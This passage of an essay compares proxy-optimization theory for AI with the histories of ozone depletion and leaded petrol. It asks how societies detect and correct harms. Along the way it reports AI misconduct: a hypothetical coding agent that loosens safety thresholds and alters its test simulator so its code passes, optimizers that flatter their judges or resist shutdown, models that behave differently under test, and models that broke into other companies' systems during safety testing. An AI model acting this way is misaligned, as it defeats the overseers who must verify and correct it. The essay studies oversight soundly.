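In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming 2026), the philosopher Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks Theorem 2 fails to explain why proxies go wrong, because it describes what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. Neth's example has two goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither good can fall below zero, and utility is their sum. If a system that maximizes happiness alone starts from 2 of each, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so utility rises slightly from 4. If it starts from 3 of each, it ends in the same place, but utility falls from 6. People with a poor starting point may therefore gain even from a crude optimizer.

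Neth also objects that Theorem 2 excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose utility can never fall below −100. The compactness condition ignores the attributes' own lower bounds, so the set of states that meet the resource constraint and have a utility of at least −100 is unbounded, and the condition fails. Even with such a limit on utility, things could still get much worse than they are now.

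Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted good is above its minimum. The robot ends with all omitted goods at their minimum, so under this condition it misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted good is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In that case, the robot leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Both conditions allow utility to have a lower limit, and both seem plausible where omitted goods matter a lot.

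Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary, as the recommender example shows. If only well-being falls to zero, the other three attributes can share the budget at about 5.8 each, for a utility of 17.3. That is better than the starting 16, and the same is true if only diversity falls to zero, so Actual Balance fails. The system still ends at 14.1 because it lowers both goods to zero. A weaker condition covers this case, requiring only that the starting state be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted goods are at their minimum together. People might be able to do without any one omitted good but not without all of them.

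These conditions concern where the robot ends up and don't involve time. Neth acknowledges that results about the short run would need further assumptions about how the robot gets there. A society that intends to correct an optimizer needs those short-run results, so Proposition 4 is more useful for this purpose than Theorem 2 or either balance condition.

Neth is sceptical about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy too, because it requires people to track the sensitivity of every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value. Neth suggests a less demanding strategy called chill optimization. People build the best proxy they can, let the system pursue it, stop it when things start getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, which they may sense without being able to say by how much.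 The strategy doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things might get worse from the start. It also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

On the even path, this strategy does very well if people notice the turn at once, because they stop the system at a utility of almost exactly 20. If they notice it three months late and the system moves at one unit a month, utility will have fallen only to 19.1. At ten units a month, the system will have reached the end of the path long before anybody reacts.

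Neth doubts that people will reliably notice. The effects of optimization may be delayed. A natural disaster or a hostile actor could also lower utility while the system was doing good, so people would have to work out the cause before they knew whether stopping the system would help. Some optimizers also distort the signal, for example by flattering the people who judge them. The strategy demands less than measuring everything, since it needs only one honest and prompt signal, but societies have often failed to get one.

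### When the objective leaves nothing out

Adding the missing goods as people notice them isn't enough, because the weights matter too. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that reward every attribute people care about but weigh them differently from the way people do. By their Theorem 6.1, some proxy of this kind will lead to the state people like least among all those in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another.

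In the recommender example, that state has 10 of one attribute and none of the others. Its utility is 10, worse than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out two attributes. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it could serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

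Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and acknowledge that they don't know how likely training is to produce one. Still, the result makes the reviewer's job harder. A regulator who taxed the factory at $10 or $60 a ton had noticed the smoke but still got the output wrong. Similarly, a human who adds well-being to the objective has to get its weight roughly right, which may take several more reviews.

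People can also satisfy the timing rule by limiting the optimizer instead of reviewing it more often. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. It proves, under its assumptions, that such a system, if sufficiently capable, causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. With the right limit on its capability, a system can do better than the status quo even if its objective contains very little of that information.

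Marklund and colleagues give the example of a power company that rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand. Reviewing the test results more often wouldn't help either, because the agent has tampered with the simulator that produces them.

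Limiting a system's capability also limits the good it can do. Marklund and colleagues would prefer a method that avoids this, and they suggest updating the objective continually as people see what the system does. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Proposition 4 gives a favourable answer only for a robot that wastes nothing, conceals nothing and accepts every change to its objective.

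### Goods that cannot come back

So far, any attribute that fell could rise again. If the human arrives late and finds the recommender at (7, 7, 1, 1), she can replace A + B with C + D, and the system will start moving back towards (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. She has some bad months because she was late.

Suppose instead that diversity and well-being cannot recover once they are low, perhaps because the people who made the community worth visiting have left for good. If she stops the system at (7, 7, 1, 1), utility stays at 16 permanently. She could free some of the budget by cutting back on ad revenue, but she could no longer use it to raise diversity or well-being.

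Irreversible harm also shortens the time available for correction. If everything can recover, people are no worse off than at the start at any review before 12.9 units on this path, and they can still have the rest. If the omitted goods can't recover, the human has to stop the system at the peak, after 6.4 units, because she can't regain anything she loses after that. At one unit a month, she finds a utility of 17.0 at the yearly review, which looks like a modest success compared with the year before. But it is permanently 3 below the peak of 20, which a review after six months would have secured almost in full, and she won't discover that loss by comparing the present with the past.

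The example gives a simple reason to take extra care with irreversible choices, in addition to the reasons economists already have. Just past the peak, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance travelled, so doubling either the speed or the delay makes the loss about four times as large. If the human stops the system a month after the peak, she permanently loses 0.1 of utility if it moves at one unit a month and 0.4 if it moves at two. At ten units a month, the system reaches the end before the month is over, and she loses 5.9.

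## The ozone layer: a global harm stopped before it was permanent

The model distinguished goods that can recover from goods that can't. The ozone layer falls between the two because it can recover, but only over most of a century. Chemical companies damaged it for decades at no cost to themselves until governments stopped them, and it has begun to recover. This is among the best precedents for expecting societies to repair the harms of AI, so it matters that it succeeded only narrowly.

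### How the gases destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies between about 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. If all the ozone overhead were brought to the pressure and temperature at the ground, it would usually form a layer only about three millimetres thick.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that hardly react with anything. They don't burn or poison people, so manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. Because they are so inert, they also last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules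 this way.

The damage is worst over Antarctica in spring, when the ozone hole forms. A ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough for high clouds to form, and reactions between chlorine and the cloud particles speed up ozone loss (NOAA, 2026).

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average, and CFC-12, the most abundant of these gases, for about 100. About 1% of the CFC-12 in the air therefore breaks down each year, and its concentration can't fall until yearly emissions drop below that amount. Halving emissions may only slow the rise. Nobody can clean these gases out of the air the way the factory's neighbours could wash off the soot once the filter was in.

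### From a warning to a treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed, based on the chemistry, that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured a loss or identified any victims. The public reacted anyway, and according to *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2008), this led to a ban on CFCs as spray-can propellants by the late 1970s, which slowed the growth in production. But by 1980 production was rising again, because manufacturers were using more CFCs in foam and refrigeration.

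Governments agreed in the Vienna Convention of 1985 that ozone depletion was a global problem, but did not yet limit any chemical. In the same year, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had dropped by more than a third. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified CFCs as the cause, but nobody had predicted a hole, because nobody had accounted for the reactions on cloud particles. An international scientific assessment, also from 1985, established a consensus that CFCs and halons (related gases containing bromine, used in fire extinguishers) were a serious threat. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

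The treaty thus came 13 years after the first warning. Its first version required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would have let the gases keep accumulating. Governments then tightened it repeatedly. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and other countries did so by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, now says that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

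The people at risk had political voice. Ultraviolet light reaches everyone, including ministers and their families, and consumers in the countries that made most of the CFCs could stop buying spray cans. People who will be alive in the 2060s had no vote, but they benefited because voters in the 1980s were afraid for themselves.

Coase's bargain, hopeless for 900 households, was also possible here because governments negotiated on behalf of everyone else. Through the treaty's Multilateral Fund, richer countries pay poorer ones to give up the gases, much as the factory's neighbours might have paid its owner. In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier contributions.

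The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty, according to the 2022 scientific assessment. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

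### The world without a treaty

To find out what the treaty had prevented, Newman and colleagues simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody ever regulated these gases. They used a NASA model in which atmospheric chemistry, sunlight and wind all affect one another. Ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools the upper atmosphere and changes the winds, which alters how fast the remaining ozone disappears. An earlier model left out this feedback, and its users stopped the simulation once 10% of the ozone was gone.

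The new simulation ran from 1974 to 2065. Newman and colleagues assumed that Molina and Rowland had never given their warning and that production of CFCs and halons grew by 3% a year, so that it was almost 15 times as high by the end. For comparison, they also simulated the future they expected and a world in which chlorine stayed at its 1960 level.

By 2020, the unregulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980. By 2065 it had lost 67%, leaving a layer averaging about one millimetre thick worldwide, roughly what NOAA measured at the South Pole on the worst day of 2026. Polar losses, once seasonal, lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where much of humanity lives.

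The physics seems fairly secure. Newman and colleagues fixed sea surface temperatures in advance, so they left out some of the warming that the CFCs would have caused as greenhouse gases, but a simpler model with different dynamics gave similar results. The assumption that nobody would act for 91 years, even after a sixth of the ozone had gone, is much less realistic. The simulation measures the harm with no correction loop, whereas the likelier alternative to the Montreal Protocol was a later treaty. At 3% growth, waiting another ten years, until 1997, would have about doubled the total amount of CFCs produced since 1974, which would have been harmful, but far less so than the simulated world of 2065.

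One result is more worrying for anyone who plans to wait for clear evidence. In the lower part of the ozone layer over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. The air there had slowly cooled until the reactions behind the Antarctic hole could begin. Somebody who watched only that region would have seen nothing wrong for almost 80 years. If governments had started work in 2053 and taken 13 years, as they did in reality, they would have finished eight years after the collapse. (Losses elsewhere would have warned them decades earlier, which is a good reason to measure in more than one place.)

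### How much was luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky. Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants and propellants, Crutzen argued, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

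If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, the same damage would have arrived about a generation earlier. CFC production grew by 12–17% a year up to 1974, and at those rates it takes between 26 and 36 years to grow sixtyfold. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so the choice of chlorine was not only luck. But nobody who made that choice was thinking about ozone, and the halons show that bromine compounds were good enough for industry to sell.

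The industry was also unusually easy to regulate. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments knew which companies to negotiate with. The largest companies could expect to sell whatever replaced CFCs, and a treaty would stop competitors from undercutting them with the old product. Regulators would have met more resistance from thousands of small producers, or from companies with nothing else to sell.

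It is harder to say how much luck was involved in finding substitutes. Suitable ones might not have existed, but the companies found them partly because they were looking. Newman and colleagues credit Molina and Rowland's work with redirecting the industry towards other compounds, and the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to fund the search.

The substitutes also had faults. Companies first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage ozone, though less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Each correction solved the problem people had noticed but left another, which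 was tolerable because there was time to correct that one too.

Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work so well, though he said he had been "pretty naive about the politics".

### A banned gas returns

The correction loop faced a test in May 2018, when *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions of this gas had risen since 2012, although countries said they had ended production by 2010. Leaks from old foam and cooling equipment could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally. The paper estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, as quoted by the EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon makers.

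The signal was subtle because the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, only more slowly than it should have been. Nothing in national reports suggested new production. The evidence that contradicted those reports came from scientists who regularly sampled the air at places such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. CFC makers never controlled the scientists' instruments, whereas the makers of leaded petrol controlled much of the evidence about lead.

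A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) identified eastern China as a main source. The region accounted for at least 40–60% of the increase, according to Chemistry World's *China identified as source of unexpected rise in CFC emissions*. NOAA scientists later found rising emissions from temperate western Asia and tropical Asia as well, ENN reported. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

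So the loop worked, and quickly once the finding was published. Most of the delay came before publication, in the six or so years after the increase began. At 13,000 tonnes a year, that adds up to nearly 80,000 tonnes, most of which will still be in the air decades from now.

The EFCTC argued that the extra emissions hardly mattered because they added only about 1% to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and, even if they continued at the same level, would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery. As a trade body, the EFCTC has an interest in playing down the emissions, but its figure may well be right. However, its argument assumes that emissions will not grow, and illegal producers who are not caught have little reason to limit their output. Ravi Ravishankara, an atmospheric scientist who took no part in the research, said in Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying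 chemical have been traced to China* (2019) that the results showed "the need for verification and continued vigilance".

The treaty's own objective was also incomplete, which left companies a legal way to keep emitting. Its drafters exempted ozone-depleting gases that are used up as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. The drafters also expected companies to use less of it over time. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% of the material escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped. Reimann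 and colleagues estimate that at current rates this will delay the recovery of ozone over the mid-latitudes by about seven years.

Scientists found both problems by measuring the air, but continued monitoring is now less certain. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, September 2026) reported a WMO warning that the world is losing the ground stations that track the ozone layer. Two months later, the treaty's members discussed building new stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

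Without long records, the ozone hole is easy to misread. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, though chlorine levels had barely changed between the two. An unusually strong polar vortex enlarged the 2026 hole, and NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger still if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their peak level of 2000. Neth's strategy for proxies, to stop when things start getting worse, would not have helped someone who had only those two years of data.

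### The same thirteen years at higher growth

Whether 13 years was short or long depends on how fast the harm was growing. In the table, production grows at a steady rate from its 1974 level. Newman and colleagues assume 3% growth, and 12% and 17% are the low and high ends of the growth they report for the years before 1974. The 30% rate is hypothetical and represents a faster optimizer. The last column gives the year when total production since 1974 would match the total that 3% growth reaches by 2058, when tropical ozone collapses in the simulation.

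| Growth a year | Yearly production after 13 years (1974 = 1) | Total over the 13 years (1974 = 1) | Total matches the 2058 level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 16 | 2058 |
| 12% | 4.4 | 28 | 2007 |
| 17% | 7.7 | 39 | 2000 |
| 30% | 30 | 98 | 1991 |

If emissions keep pace with production, they rise about 1.5-fold between the warning and the treaty at 3% annual growth, and about 30-fold at 30%. Because these gases last so long, total emissions matter more than the yearly figure, and the total is about six times as high at 30% as at 3%. To hold emissions at 30% growth to the 3% total, governments would have had to finish in a little over six and a half years, so growth ten times as fast only halves the time available. But the final years of delay add a much larger share of the total when growth is faster. At 3%, the last three of the 13 years contribute about a quarter of the total, while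 at 30% they contribute more than the previous ten combined.

The dates in the last column are only a rough guide to the margin. Ozone loss depends on how much gas is in the upper atmosphere and how cold it is there, and the gas takes years to arrive. Refrigerant sales also could not have grown 30% a year for long, because people need only so many refrigerators. But the industry had actually been growing at 12–17% a year, and growth of 17% would have brought the 2058 total forward to 2000, 13 years after the treaty instead of 71. Growth slowed partly because people took the 1974 warning seriously and gave up spray cans, so governments owed some of the time they had in 1987 to what the public had done a decade earlier.

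Some of the conditions that helped here would have remained with a faster optimizer. People under a thinning ozone layer would still have had votes and money to withhold, and Molina and Rowland's chemistry would have been just as correct. The instruments would have been just as accurate, but too slow. It took about six years to discover the illegal CFC-11, and emissions growing at 30% a year increase almost fivefold in that time.

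The ozone layer would also have healed no faster, because the gases break down at the same slow pace however quickly an optimizer does its damage. If production had grown by 30% a year until 1987 and then stopped, the extra CFC-11 would have taken most of a century to clear, and the extra CFC-12 well over a century, on top of the present wait until 2066. The damage would still have been chemically reversible, but not within the lifetime of anyone who lived through it.

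## Leaded petrol: an industry that controlled the evidence of harm

The companies behind leaded petrol paid for most of the research into whether it was dangerous, employed the best-known expert on the question, and could stop the scientists they funded from publishing. CFC manufacturers, by contrast, had no control over the instruments that detected the illegal CFC-11. American drivers began buying leaded petrol in 1923, but the United States did not restrict it on health grounds until half a century later.

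### The conference of 1925

In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. GM and DuPont sold petrol containing it as "Ethyl Gasoline" and left the word "lead" off the label. Workers at the three plants that made the additive soon began to hallucinate, and some died in straitjackets. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Needleman, a physician whose research the lead industry attacked, is hardly neutral, but other accounts agree on the main events. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, the deaths became a public controversy in 1924, and executives responded by falsely claiming that there was no alternative to lead.

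The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, brought together industrialists, trade unionists and doctors. He told them that no federal law gave the Service power over the product, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson of Yale, Alice Hamilton of Harvard and others predicted that leaded petrol would raise lead levels in the general population, but they had few measurements to support this. Most of the data came from the companies or from government studies the companies had sponsored.

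Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old physician whom GM had hired the year before, spoke for the industry. He treated the danger to factory workers as a problem the companies could fix with discipline and careful handling. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anybody could show an "actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should abandon such a useful product "on the basis of opinion".

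Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this rule suited the industry whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. The companies had been right to sell it if it was harmless, and if it wasn't, they could keep selling it for the decades it would take to prove the harm. A New York doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, keeping the fuel off the market until somebody showed it wasn't poisonous.

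Kehoe's rule had some justification, because nobody can prove that a substance is perfectly safe, and a society that demanded such proof would do without many good things. The rule did so much damage because the people who benefited from a lack of proof of harm also came to control the research into that harm.

The industry gained control of the evidence through a funding decision. The conference had asked for a committee of seven experts, paid only from public funds. In January 1926, after less than eight months, the committee reported "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided its distribution and use were properly regulated. It also warned that wider use might cause chronic illness that a short study would miss, and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left any further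 studies to the industry. Sales resumed in June, and many people understood the report to mean that leaded petrol was safe.

### One laboratory

The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He also served as medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on the additive. Needleman writes that industry provided virtually all the money for research on lead over the next 50 years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Kehoe told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safety standards for lead.

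Kehoe's most influential finding was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He compared workers who handled the lead additive at GM's plant in Dayton with other workers there, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that the second group had been exposed too, he travelled to a village outside Mexico City to test people there. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe detected and dismissed.

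He may well have believed his results. His instruments, chemicals and laboratory air all contained lead, so samples with very little lead of their own would have seemed to contain more. A laboratory with different funding might have caught the contamination in the 1930s.

Kehoe also held that lead was harmless below a threshold. In 1966 he testified that doctors had not seen lead poisoning begin in young children with blood lead below about 80 micrograms per decilitre. By 2009, American health authorities considered 10 micrograms per decilitre a cause for concern.

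The additive used more than 100,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1950s and more than 270,000 by the early 1970s. Nriagu estimates that Americans burned over six million tons in total between 1926 and 1985. If use had risen steadily from nothing in 1926 to 100,000 tons a year in 1952, they would have burned only about 1.3 million tons by then. On that assumption, even a ban as late as 1952 would have prevented nearly four fifths of the total.

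### A cleaner laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. He was measuring minute amounts of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from his own laboratory was swamping the samples. To keep it out, he filtered the air, purified the water and chemicals, and made everyone wear gowns and masks.

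With these methods Patterson could measure lead in places where others had detected only contamination they had introduced themselves. He found much more lead in seawater near the surface than in the older, deep water. He calculated that if the rest of the world's oceans were similar, leaded petrol could easily account for the excess.

Patterson estimated the natural amount of lead in people by comparing lead with barium. Both metals travel with calcium from rock into soil, plants, animals and finally human bone. Living things take up calcium readily and keep most of the barium out, so the ratio of barium to calcium is about 100 times lower in people than in rock. The ratio of lead to calcium ought to fall in much the same way, but in people it was about as high as in rock. Patterson concluded in 1965 that the typical amount of lead in Americans, which Kehoe had taken to be natural, was around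 100 times the natural amount. Direct measurements some 25 years later put the figure nearer 1,000.

The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. He recommended publishing it, so that Patterson would "display these faults" to everyone.

Oil companies paid for much of Patterson's research because a colleague, Harrison Brown, had persuaded them that lead in ocean sediments might help them find oil. Patterson told a Caltech interviewer that after he blamed petrol for lead pollution, the companies cut him off and tried to get the Atomic Energy Commission to do the same. According to Needleman, who relied partly on a letter from Patterson, visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money in the hope of favourable results, the Public Health Service let his contract lapse, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired.

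He continued his research with federal science grants, and the military flew his equipment to the polar regions. He found that lead in the northern ice had increased 200- to 300-fold since the 1700s. Other laboratories needed about 20 years to match his measurements of lead in snow.

The oil industry helped pay for the research that produced evidence against its fuel. Three things protected that research: Patterson chose what to measure, his department chairman defended him, and he could find other money when the first funder stopped paying.

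### Taking the lead out

At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe said that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive" and that the air in Cincinnati contained no more lead than before, despite the extra traffic. Needleman points out that Kehoe's earlier samples had come more often from industrial sites, which could explain the apparent improvement. Patterson gave the senators figures from a separate network of air monitors showing that lead in the city's air had risen.

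Before 1970, no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from hazards of this kind. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assigned lead regulation to two first-year employees, mostly because nobody else was free. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) reports that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and that an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that people needed lead for healthy growth. It also reports that the federal health department opposed the rule, partly because its experts thought old paint was the real problem.

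The EPA had meanwhile paid the National Research Council for an independent assessment. The panel did not include Patterson, while employees of DuPont and Ethyl served as consultants and drafted parts of the report. The EPA chose not to rely on the report. It also avoided relying on Patterson, though it thought he was probably right, because the industry had worked hard to discredit him and a single defeat in court could have overturned the whole rule. Instead, the agency assembled many studies by other scientists, especially on lead in the dirt and dust where children played.

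An environmental group sued, and a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide. In December 1973 the agency issued a rule intended to cut lead emissions from cars by 60–65% by 1980. Ethyl challenged the rule, and three judges set it aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976.

Needleman's studies of children strengthened the case for going further. In 1979 he compared pupils by the amount of lead in their shed milk teeth. Those with the most scored about four points lower on an IQ test, though none had obvious symptoms. According to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, doctors had thought lead poisoning was a short, treatable illness, and this research showed that its effects could last. The industry tried to discredit Needleman too but failed.

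| Event | Year | Years since sales began |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists warn of harm to the public | 1925 | 2 |
| Patterson publishes his estimate for the human body | 1965 | 42 |
| EPA issues its first health-based limit | 1973 | 50 |
| The limit survives in court and takes effect | 1976 | 53 |
| United States bans leaded petrol for cars | 1996 | 73 |
| Algeria, the last country, stops selling it for cars | 2021 | 98 |

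One country took 51 years from the 1925 warning to set a working limit, whereas a global treaty followed the first ozone warning within 13 years. Wentworth cites leaded petrol as a harm that takes decades to appear, which explains only part of the delay, since experts had predicted the harm before most people had bought the fuel. Much of the time was spent disputing evidence that the industry had largely funded.

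The average American child had 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1978 and 3.6 when Needleman wrote 20 years later. Bridbord and Hanson report that between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98%. Less lead in paint and food also helped, but blood levels closely followed the amount of lead in petrol. Type Investigations (2000) cites an EPA estimate that lead-related heart disease had been killing as many as 5,000 Americans a year. Cleaner petrol lowered the lead in children's blood within a few years, but it did not reverse the damage lead had already done to their brains.

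Even honest researchers could not have measured the full harm earlier. Until the phase-out began, almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers nationwide faced the problem Kehoe had faced in Dayton, with no low-exposure group for comparison.

Evidence of harm was only part of the reason lead was removed from petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollutants, so new cars would have needed unleaded petrol anyway. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* gives this as the reason for the removal. Bridbord and Hanson, defending their own rule, reply that it reduced lead emissions from older cars sooner and encouraged action in countries that didn't require converters. Both explanations are probably right, but the scientists would have had to fight longer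 if lead hadn't damaged converters.

### What outsiders could reach

Correction needed at least one competent source of evidence that the industry did not control. The critics of 1925 were independent but had hardly any data, and Kehoe had plenty of data but worked for Ethyl. Patterson had both the skill and enough freedom to use it. (Independence didn't make him infallible. In 1980 he predicted that lead would probably prove to have made older American cities "more or less uninhabitable".)

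He also had access to evidence that anyone could collect without Ethyl's permission, because lead was in the snow, the sea, roadside dust and children's teeth.

The developer of an advanced AI system owns the model, its training data and the records of its use, and employs many of the people best qualified to study it. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, much as they could test exhaust fumes. They can't examine an unreleased model, or see what a company's AI agents do on its own computers, unless the company lets them. Even then the company may limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of the evidence in a 2026 assessment by METR, an outside evaluator. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, a problem that researchers measuring lead in ice didn't face.

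AI developers have been more open than Ethyl was. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. These admissions were embarrassing and gave regulators something to act on. But they can't show how many other incidents occurred, so the public has to trust companies to notice incidents and choose to report them.

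A government could demand access that researchers can't get, just as the EPA eventually did more about lead than any scientist could. The United States has started to review advanced models before release but has told the public little about how. In June 2026, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the government's main AI testing centre to pause publication of its model reviews. The administration completed a voluntary framework for pre-release review around the start of August. According to The Next Web, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models are covered are classified. The framework itself isn't, but an official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models.

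Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, which include the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies and playing firms off against one another. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had then refused to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's letter withholds all 30 records in full, including the seven-page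 framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government cites national security, confidential business information and its right to private advice.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help hackers or let developers train for the test. The secrecy also doesn't show that anyone has captured the testers, who may be skilled and independent, and a secret review could still stop a dangerous model. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests are good or whether officials act on the results. The Public Health Service ignored its committee's warning in 1926, but later critics could cite the warning because the Service had published it.

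Public-records requests are also slow. In *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the backlog of federal requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to answer even a simple request.

### Cheaper measurement

AI should also make independent research much cheaper, which would have helped a great deal with lead. For about two decades, only Patterson's laboratory could make the hardest measurements. An AI system might have taught other chemists his methods much sooner. If anyone had given it Kehoe's records from Cincinnati, it could have detected in minutes that he had changed where he took his samples.

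People already use AI in this way against ordinary pollution. The United Nations Environment Programme uses machine learning to search satellite images for large methane leaks, and notifies the governments and companies responsible. In 2025, most of its notices still went unanswered. Easier detection shortens only the first part of the correction loop, and somebody with authority must still require cuts, as the EPA did for lead in petrol in 1973.

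AI could therefore make feedback channels stronger than ever for harms that leave traces in the world, such as pollution, lost jobs or hacked companies. It helps much less with what happens inside an AI company. Patterson could collect all the snow he wanted but had to invent a way to analyse it, whereas researchers who study AI may soon be able to analyse samples cheaply but have none from inside these companies.

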